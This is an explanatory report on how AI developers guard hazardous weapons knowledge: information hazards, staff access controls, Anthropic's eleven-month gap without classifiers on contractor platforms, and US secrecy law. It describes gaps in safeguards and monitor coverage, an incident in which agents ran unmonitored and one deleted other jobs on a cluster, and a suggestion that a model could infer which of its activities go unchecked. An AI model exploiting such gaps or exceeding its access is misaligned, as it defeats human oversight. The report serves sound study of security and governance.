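# How AI developers handle hazardous weapons knowledge: internal access, information hazards and the limits of telling a model to refuse

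## What hazardous knowledge do AI developers hold, and why?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI developers build large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and write replies to users' requests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that this text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions about biology. A model that can explain virology to a student has therefore also learned information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The companies try to stop their models from giving that information to anyone who wants to build such a weapon.

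To prevent its models from giving dangerous help with weapons, an AI developer has to handle the knowledge it wants to contain. Its staff cannot tell whether a model gives dangerous help until someone has worked out what that help would consist of, and a program that blocks dangerous answers needs examples to learn from. So safety teams collect some weapons-relevant knowledge from specialists, write some themselves and have models generate more. The developer ends up with this knowledge in its models, as a by-product of general training, and also in documents and datasets created only to make the models safe.

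### Dual-use knowledge and information hazards

Dual-use knowledge can serve legitimate work, such as vaccine research, but can also be used to cause serious harm. Much of biology is dual-use. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues give the example of research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Health officials need it to develop countermeasures, but someone could also use it to turn disease into a weapon. They argue that nobody can blacklist the purely harmful facts and publish the rest freely, because a lot of information falls between clearly harmful and clearly safe. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, makes the same point in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times article in The Irish Times. She says that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote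 or a vaccine.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information. An unpublished file can therefore be an information hazard if it might get out. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a capable reader who learns that something works, or merely that it is possible, can fill in the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that anyone could already have looked up. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for the most promising one, so a document that narrows the search saves them work. Bostrom infers that the more effectively defenders focus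 on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker.

A developer's list of the weapons scenarios that worry it most is a conclusion of this sort. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company switched on for its model Claude Opus 4, but omits details of the scenarios the company prioritised. Anthropic said it left them out because publishing them might make attempts at misuse more likely.

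Facts that are harmless individually can become hazardous together. Lewis and colleagues note that many biological risks require several pieces of information, and that each piece is more hazardous when more of the others are known. Someone who gathers the scattered pieces, puts them in order and corrects the errors has done work that no single published paper does. Lewis and colleagues had individual discoveries in mind, so applying their point to compilations is an inference, though a small one. They treat information as high-risk when it adds significantly to the capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available, and a reliable compilation can do that even when every entry comes from the open literature. They also warn that the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of carrying out a technique.

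How hazardous a fact is also depends on who might read it. Lewis and colleagues think easily discovered information can circulate if the only plausible misusers are a few sophisticated groups, since those groups probably have it already. But if there are many unsophisticated misusers, even an obvious insight may be one that most of them would never reach alone. Developers of a chatbot that anyone can sign up for have to plan for these unsophisticated misusers.

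### Files, working text and weights

How well a company can guard knowledge depends on where it is stored. The simplest place is a file, such as a report, a spreadsheet of test questions or a folder of transcripts. Ordinary computer systems check the identity of anyone who tries to open it, so an administrator can choose which colleagues have access, keep a record of who opened the file, and delete it when nobody needs it.

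When a model answers a question, it also draws on a working text, which consists of the user's question, standing instructions from whoever runs the service and, often, documents that software has fetched to help with the answer. Permissions can still work here if they are applied early enough. *Permit* (2026), a paper on access control for language models, describes the common practice, in which software filters the fetched documents or removes sensitive fields from the finished answer. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that models often use all the information available to them, with no built-in way to recognise who is entitled to what.

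The weights are the numbers that make up a model and store what it has learned. Training adjusts them gradually over the whole body of text, so no particular weight corresponds to a paragraph in a virology textbook. An administrator therefore can't set permissions on that paragraph within the model, and everyone who can send the model a question uses the same weights. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) concludes that the access boundaries of traditional systems no longer hold for generative models.

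Li and colleagues write the probability that a model gives an answer *Y* as a function of the question *Q*, the supplied context *E*, the available tools *G* and the weights *θ*. They attach permission labels to the question, context, tools and user, and add a policy function *φ*, which equals 1 when the user's labels entitle them to everything the request needs and 0 otherwise. A model that respected permissions would answer normally when *φ* = 1 and refuse when *φ* = 0. An ordinary model has no *φ*. Even with one, knowledge in the weights remains the hard case, because the system has to infer from the question's wording what knowledge the answer would draw on, whereas a fetched document can arrive already labelled.

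Developers can alter the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can add knowledge or change how a model responds without adding any.

Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. Developers typically fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. They can also give the model a written instruction to withhold the material. The term "instructed refusal" covers both refusal training and written instructions.

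A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to provide information it would normally refuse to give. It can succeed because the model still contains the knowledge. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most of the questions in a field.

A classifier is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block it. Anthropic runs classifiers in real time on what users send and what Claude writes. They can stop an answer that Claude would otherwise give.

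### What the safety work produces

Work on these safeguards starts from a threat model, an account of who might attempt what, by which route, and where an AI system's help would matter. The company uses it to decide what to test for and what to block. Anthropic built its threat model with advice from specialists at Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere. These specialists described routes to a weapon that require much knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently have one or more bottleneck steps. Defenders want to concentrate on these bottlenecks, which are also what an attacker would most like to know about.

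Developers also hold test questions, each with an answer that an expert will vouch for, so that the model's reply can be marked. One widely used set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which poses troubleshooting problems from laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on it. Longer exercises produce more hazardous material. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, and biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. The exercise was meant to find out how much Claude helped, but it also produced a set of plans and an expert guide to what separates a good one from a bad one.

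Tests like these need a model that answers, because a refusal tells the examiner little about what the model knows. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero, so the scores don't separate inability from refusal. Developers therefore keep helpful-only models, versions without refusal training, for testing and for making training data. In the planning exercise, Anthropic used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that helpful-only versions also let government testers score harmful output precisely and measure capability. Unlike someone who has only a leaked transcript, a person with access to a helpful-only model can ask for new answers.

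In red teaming, a company's own staff and hired outside scientists make authorised attempts to get a system to fail, in order to find its weaknesses. Engineers use the transcripts to see what to fix, and transcripts of successful attempts contain the hazardous answer in full.

Classifiers also need training data. Anthropic's staff divided uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that could be permissible but touch on the threat model. They used this written scheme to generate synthetic prompts and answers in every category, then trained the classifiers on them. The company therefore created some prohibited exchanges itself in order to block others like them. When testers find a new jailbreak, a model can write large numbers of variants for further training. A classifier can learn to recognize dangerous answers from synthetic examples that are incorrect, so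 this material may be less hazardous than an expert's answer key.

After release, developers also gain hazardous knowledge from users' conversations. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate monitors over past conversations, within limits on privacy and retention, to find jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed and to count false alarms. Such checks can find cases like the five Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* describes these cases, relaying reporting by The Guardian. Some of the researchers looked for ways around the restrictions after an initial refusal. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a reviewer has to read the technical content to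 tell the two apart.

Governments give AI developers information that a company can hardly gather for itself, chiefly about what hostile groups intend. This helps developers choose which scenarios to test and safeguard against. Anthropic says it has gained valuable insights from voluntary work with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also gave trusted government testers sensitive material of its own: its safeguard designs, its documented vulnerabilities and its content policies, including specific prohibited requests.

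### How much does secrecy achieve?

Much of what a chatbot can say about dangerous biology is already published, and developers and biosecurity specialists disagree about what follows from that. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (April 2026) describes the disagreement. Experts who test AI products for catastrophic risks had shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper, in which publicly available models offered planning and logistics as well as facts. A company had hired one of these experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a model before its release. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient.

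Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google's biology experts judged that the chats they reviewed, which came from an earlier model, contained publicly available information and were harmless. An OpenAI spokesperson said the ChatGPT example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause real-world harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that plausible-sounding text is different from what a person would need to act, and that her company deliberately refuses more biology requests than necessary as a precaution.

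The specialists objected to how the information had been assembled and tailored. The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, since experienced groups often find it harder to turn an agent into a weapon than to make it. A scientist the Times did not name had received an 8,000-word answer to a single request. He judged it partly inaccurate but still a significant help to someone with bad intentions.

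A dozen or so conversations chosen by worried experts can show what models are able to produce, but not how often they produce it. Outsiders also can't check the experts' verdicts, because the evidence that might settle the argument is itself an information hazard. The paper withheld the specifics of Relman's case at his request, and Kevin Esvelt, the geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied several of the transcripts, considered others too dangerous to share.

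Controlled comparisons partly avoid this problem, because they measure how much a model helps without anyone publishing its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models help novices beyond what they can already find online, using 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. In Anthropic's planning exercise, participants with Claude 4 models also scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes.

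These were desk exercises with models from mid-2025 or earlier, and the laboratory results are weaker. Anthropic's 2024 pilot found no benefit from Claude in basic laboratory tasks, though it had only eight participants and the internet-only group did surprisingly well. In a larger laboratory trial in 2025, the models often gave novices wrong advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises. The analysts took this to suggest that novices were held back by more than a lack of tacit knowledge. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, so bad advice is not a reliable protection. Relman himself told the Financial Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk.

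Still, the comparisons and Anthropic's own reasoning both suggest that public availability is not a complete answer. The company describes the internet as cluttered with contradictory and misleading information, and points out that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. It designed its Claude Opus 4 safeguards to address long, repeated assistance rather than single, commonly available facts. The specialists start from similar premises, so the remaining dispute is over whether particular answers were good enough to matter.

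Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues recount how, in 2013, researchers reported a new subtype of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins appeared not to neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. That left few other groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. A company that withholds its threat models runs a similar risk, because outside experts cannot tell it if it has picked the wrong ones. Bostrom adds that a visible attempt to hide an idea can convince an adversary that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues therefore look for arrangements between full openness and full secrecy, such as verifying who is accessing a particular piece of information. Esvelt similarly wants AI companies to block their models from helping the general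 public with a wider range of biology, and to allow that help only for approved users.

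## Who inside a company can see it?

An AI company can restrict access to a hazardous file more easily among its staff than among its customers, because it hires the staff and runs their computers. The usual principle is need-to-know access, which gives each person only the information their task requires. Anthropic has published enough about its controls for an outsider to follow an employee's request for access from start to finish. It has also disclosed several failures, which suggest that it guards its model weights more closely than the conversations that staff and contractors can have with its models.

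### A request for the weights

Under the controls that Anthropic described in May 2025, an engineer who needs to work directly with a new model's weights first proves their identity with a physical security key, which a thief can't copy down like a password. The engineer then justifies the request, and a second person has to approve it at the time. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic's systems send security events to a central log, where software searches for suspicious activity and raises alerts, and the company separately monitors access to the weights. It also plants decoys that no honest user has a reason to open. In May 2025, about 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

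The approval step is called two-party authorization. Its main benefit is that an attacker who takes over one employee's account still can't reach the weights alone. The approver can judge the request by the engineer's justification, and an investigator can later compare that justification with what the engineer did. Because permissions expire, few accounts can open the weights on any given day, so the security team has less to watch. An approver who agrees to every request adds little protection, and Anthropic's description gives no figure for how many requests approvers turn down.

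Most employees should never need to make such a request. Anthropic applies least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the permissions its owner's job requires. Its non-binding plans from October 2024, which preceded these controls, included research tools that would let researchers run experiments on a model without direct access to its weights, so that they could not copy it (Anthropic, 2026).

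Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored, which slows theft by anyone who gets in. Weights are very large files, so copying them out under such a limit takes a long time. In a hypothetical case, one terabyte of weights behind a limit of ten megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to copy, and the security team could spot the unusual traffic and block it in that time. Anthropic called this control preliminary and somewhat experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

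A limit on outbound data helps protect model weights because the files are so large, but it can't protect a document small enough to email or memorise. At ten megabytes a second, a ten-megabyte folder of test questions and expert answers could be copied out in one second.

### The insiders the standard leaves out

These controls belong to Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which is meant to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations and the company's own employees. A footnote defines a basic insider as someone with no access, even temporary, to systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic commits to robust controls against basic insiders but puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with insiders whom a state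 has recruited or coerced.

By this definition, the engineer in the example is a sophisticated insider simply because they can make the request. The procedure would still hinder a dishonest engineer, who would need an approver and would leave a record, but Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 controls would stop such a person.

The exclusion was broader than the one in place until May 2025, which explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision of its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the reasons. The weapons scenarios behind the standard involve large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft was, and that the few employees capable of stealing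 a model did not change the risk much.

This argument is reasonable for an employee who steals a model for private use. It is weaker for one who publishes the weights or passes them on, because a single theft could then give many people the unguarded model that the scenarios describe. Anthropic itself warned that anyone with stolen weights can run the model elsewhere, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. The argument also covers only theft, and an employee who can already question a model that will answer can get dangerous information without stealing anything.

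Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. The new version asks developers to make a strong argument that their safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The policy's recommendations for that level mention individual users, small teams and the theft of model weights, but not malicious employees.

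The policy covers those employees only at a much later threshold, when AI systems can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research. It then recommends that a developer show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not get significant help towards causing a catastrophe. The developer would have to take account of internal tools that are less restricted than its public products. It would probably also need internal rules on use, and controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting round them. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plan for that stage is to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

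By August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached that stage. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company still thought its models could not fully substitute for its research staff, and that its security for weights remained at ASL-3. The strongest protection against insiders therefore depends on how far AI research is automated, which has little to do with when an employee could first misuse an internal model to learn about weapons.

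### What about everything else?

Anthropic's published rules cover its other hazardous material, such as helpful-only models, threat models, expert answer keys and transcripts of successful jailbreaks, in much less detail. The May 2025 document describes a request procedure only for weights. It also states that weights are only one part of the company's security programme, and it describes only some of more than 100 new controls, so Anthropic may well restrict its weapons files tightly. But neither that document nor version 3.4 of the policy states which employees can open those files or how many can use a helpful-only model.

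Anthropic's plans from October 2024 come closest to answering this. The company intended to give employees different clearance levels, classify its data by sensitivity and set detailed permissions for each role. It also wanted to divide its assets into compartments, so that an intruder or a dishonest employee who got into one would not reach the rest. Its examples of sensitive data were training techniques and training settings, which are mainly commercial secrets. Some version of the scheme exists, since the 2026 policy refers to "regular-clearance" staff, but the published outline doesn't show where weapons information fits.

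Anthropic's policy does have a general rule for models with weaker safeguards. Since October 2024, the policy has treated public and internal use differently. Models on general release must withstand intensive red teaming, while Anthropic relies on access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted outside users. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires these substitutes to give "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested measures are vetting users, securing their access, monitoring what they do, keeping logs and preparing a response to incidents.

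The company needs some rule of this kind because it keeps producing models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals among the variants whose behaviour it assessed. Under the rule, protection depends on controlling who uses the model rather than on the model's refusals. If the company neither vets those users nor keeps usable records of what they ask, little protection remains.

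### Eleven months without classifiers

This happened on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people hired through outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers for training. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it in detail.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model protected by classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Some contractors only rated a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

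The gap arose because the platforms' traffic carried a flag, meant for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off the classifiers' blocking. The flag also turned off their logging, so the conversations never reached any review process, and nobody could find a suspicious one later without going back to the raw transcripts. This helps to explain why the gap lasted eleven months. Users soon complain when a classifier blocks too much, but switching off a classifier and its log produces nothing that anyone would notice.

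Turning off the classifiers left in place whatever refusal training each model had, so these were not helpful-only models. But Anthropic had added the classifiers because it did not think refusal training was enough to stop a determined user.

The contractors had also been weakly vetted, by their vendors rather than by Anthropic. Many vendors, the Risk Report said, "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two chemical and biological threat models, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources seek a known type of weapon. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red teamers have an innocent reason to ask for dangerous answers because it is their job to do so.

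The platforms fell short of Anthropic's own rule for internal use because they lacked adequate vetting, monitoring and logs at the same time. The company had been stricter with the partners that host its models on their computers. Its May 2025 document required them to have audit logs, approval for access and protection against insider threats. Those partners could have lost the model weights, whereas the people supplied by the feedback vendors could only ask the models questions. That may be why nobody thought of the vendors as a comparable risk, although Anthropic has not said so.

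### What the review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

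The review is good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and searched all of them, and people read every flagged conversation that had no obvious explanation. Someone who spent weeks asking for help with a weapon in plain language would probably have stood out.

This is weaker evidence about a careful person, because Claude Sonnet 5 could flag only what looked harmful in the text, and a skilled user can split a project into questions that look like ordinary biology. Anthropic had identified red teaming as a job that a threat actor could have taken, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from that work. If a random sample of 30 contains nothing concerning, there could still be as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation also assumes that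 a reader could tell a malicious red teamer from a diligent one, when both would ask for the same thing. The reading that The Next Web describes did not include the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, and some of those employees may have been the sophisticated insiders whom the security standard leaves out.

Anthropic expects dangerous help to consist mainly of long, repeated assistance, so it worries less about short exchanges. Thezvi agrees that sustained help is probably worse, but points out that a group might be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single good answer could make a substantial difference. Transcripts also don't show what the user did afterwards, so a finding of no misuse means only that the reviewers recognised none in the conversations they read.

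Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In February, while the gap was still open, it had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August it said that it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk in the February report, and that the rating at the time should have been "low".

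This loss of confidence seems justified, and it matters more than a one-word change in a rating. When a company estimates its own risk, it assumes its safeguards are running wherever it believes they are. Thezvi also thinks the likelihood of similar mistakes is the right thing to worry about. He writes that if he heard someone had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had found a route with no classifier on it rather than used a jailbreak.

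The Next Web also describes a second incident on the same platforms that supports him. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. They had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests directly to a model, through a security flaw and had then used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day.

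Nobody in this incident took model weights or reached customer data or the company's core networks. Everything the ASL-3 security standard was written to protect stayed safe. But the contractors could still ask a very capable model any question, and for someone who wants to know how to do something, that may be as useful as having a copy of it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Thezvi agrees that a weapons project is unlikely, and would worry more that the contractors had collected the model's answers to train a rival system.

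Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether rivals' safeguards are better or worse. Any company that collects human feedback on its models has to decide whether its safeguards apply to the people who give that feedback, and Anthropic overlooked the question for almost a year.

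### Agents that inherit an employee's access

Some of the users inside an AI company are AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and using other software. An agent often has the permissions of the employee who started it, so controls on staff access have to cover agents too. The August Risk Report describes a case in which the controls did not cover them.

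According to thezvi, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The task involved starting more agents on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that held very sensitive resources. Because old instructions were still in place, the new agents ran unmonitored and without asking for permission. One agent then deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident, which led staff to notice what was happening and shut it down.

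The sensitive resources may have had nothing to do with weapons. The case is relevant because no one had decided to give these agents such broad access. It resulted from one employee's permissions, a gap in monitoring and an out-of-date setting. Two-party authorization is designed for a person who requests access at a particular moment, and it does little about software that starts more software using access someone already has. The discovery was also a matter of luck, since an agent that read files without deleting any might have gone unnoticed for longer.

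Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover all employees, or all activity on clusters with very sensitive resources, and said it was working on this. According to Thezvi's extracts from the report, one automated monitor checks what the models write for most internal users when the models use extended reasoning. It covers all such output from the most common agent software, and 5 per cent of other such output that shows signs of tool use. A second monitor also checks users' prompts, but it covers only a quarter of the exchanges in which the common coding agents might do something consequential, and 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. Further automatic filtering removes most false alarms, along with some real problems, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

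Thezvi objects that a capable model could work out which of its activities nobody checks. He would prefer a random chance of review for every output, however harmless it looks.

These monitors were built to catch models that deceive their users, sabotage their tasks, weaken security or evade oversight. They were not built to catch an employee who asks a cooperative model one question after another about pathogens, although other security systems may look for that. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding uses from this monitoring, but it keeps logs of most of them.

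### How many people should read the full risk report?

Under strict need-to-know access, few people can see enough to notice a mistake. The staff who ran the feedback platforms may not have known what the safety case for the models assumed, and the staff who wrote the safety case evidently did not have the platforms in mind. Internal scrutiny works only if some employees can see more than their own tasks require.

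Anthropic's policy tries to guarantee this by committing the company to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. The policy lists this commitment among its measures to promote accountability. Anthropic can redact the public version, for example to protect public safety or trade secrets. It must obtain an external review if the report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions hide so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Employees who have read the full text are in a position to object if they think the public version hides that much.

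Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

The figure of 200 replaced a broader requirement, in force until 8 July 2026, that Anthropic share unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff. The company explained that some information might be both important to its risk assessment and sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation, particularly as the workforce grew. For a pilot risk report the year before, Anthropic (2025) had made all the redacted text available to its technical employees in general and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It had also asked METR and an internal stress-testing team whether the redactions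 were appropriate.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a risk report can explain whether a safeguard works without reproducing the answers it should block. The 200 readers therefore don't all need to learn anything about pathogens. But they may learn which safeguards are weak, which is also an information hazard. Each additional reader makes a leak a little more likely and gives the company another chance to catch an error. Anthropic has not explained why 200 is the right number, and the policy does not specify how the company will choose the readers. If managers picked only people close to the original decisions, the rule would provide much less scrutiny than one would expect from 200 readers.

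Wide circulation didn't prevent the mistake in February either. The broader rule was in force by then, but the report it applied to did not treat the feedback platforms as a risk. Readers can check the reasoning in a report fairly easily, but to notice that the report leaves out a whole system, they would have to know that the system existed, that it handled traffic from outside contractors and that the classifiers did not apply to it.

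For the August report, Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review the draft. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the exercise took 24 minutes. The review described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have given a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

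A model can search far more internal material in that time than any employee could. But a Claude model was assessing its own developer's claims about Claude models, as noted at the start of the review, and readers outside the company can't check its verdict on an incident they aren't allowed to see. The exercise also required Anthropic to give one more system very broad access to its internal records, the kind of access that need-to-know rules are meant to limit.

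An external reviewer would be more independent. Under the policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights. A few outsiders could therefore read almost all of the report without the company circulating it to hundreds of people. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, has had the power to request such a review. It did not request one for the August report.

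## How do companies use weapons information that governments control?

Governments control some of the most sensitive knowledge about weapons, and a company can't decide for itself who sees it. A reviewer who reads almost all of a company's risk report may therefore still find gaps in it. When Anthropic wanted to know whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the people best able to judge the models' answers were government specialists, who may not explain their judgements to anyone without a clearance.

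### Classified information and Restricted Data

American officials classify most secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. To classify information, an authorised official must judge that disclosing it could damage national security, and the government must own it, control it or have produced it. The subjects that officials may classify include the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Readers need a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know.

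A threat model that a company's staff write from published papers is therefore not classified, however useful it would be to an attacker. The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that they don't reveal separately. But this rule doesn't cover a collection that a company makes for itself, because the government neither owns nor controls it. Lewis and colleagues had a similar worry about combining pieces of biological information.

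A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, governs nuclear weapons information. It created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The definition has no requirement about who produced the information.

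Restricted Data also tends to stay secret longer. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), ordinary classified documents lose their classification automatically on a set date or event unless an official exempts them. A document containing Restricted Data always needs a review first, and only Energy Department reviewers can release it. Outside the Defense Department, anyone who reads Restricted Data at the Secret or Top Secret level needs the Energy Department's "Q" clearance, which requires a background investigation.

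Lawyers call this information "born secret". The Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if a student worked it out alone. Anyone who passes it on commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe it will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

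In 1979, the US government went to court to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government accepted that the science was publicly available, but argued that the article presented concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge issued a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year, after other people had published similar material, so no appeal court ruled on whether it can suppress information that a private citizen has put together from open sources.

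The Energy Department's rules fit awkwardly with the phrase "born secret". According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then notify the public, though the notice need not give any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. A company could conclude that its work is unclassified until that determination is made. It could also read the Act as covering the work from the start, with the determination only confirming its status. A careful company would have to plan for both interpretations.

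### What if a model works it out?

Congress wrote the Act long before machines could produce weapon designs. Zhang and Henderson think a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon may well count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled them from public sources. They suggest that if anyone can download a model's weights and extract the information, some or all of the weights might be Restricted Data. If the company keeps the weights and can filter what users see, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

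That would be a relief to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not release the weights of their leading models. But the distinction holds only if the filters work, and Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on one group of platforms for eleven months.

It is also unclear whose state of mind would matter. A court would presumably look at the developer's, since the model can't be a defendant. Zhang and Henderson note that the judge in the Progressive case seemed to take the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm. They think a court could treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned of such dangers, as Anthropic did in October 2024. If courts took that view, a company that tested its models and published its concerns would create evidence against itself that it could have avoided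 by not testing.

A company that tests its models for secret weapons information can't easily interpret the results. If its red team gets a plausible weapon design from a model, nobody on the team can check it against the real designs, because those are secret. An official who confirmed the design would be disclosing a secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions and to create a process for evaluating models from smaller developers. The biggest companies can manage for now by talking privately with officials.

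### When showing a colleague a file counts as an export

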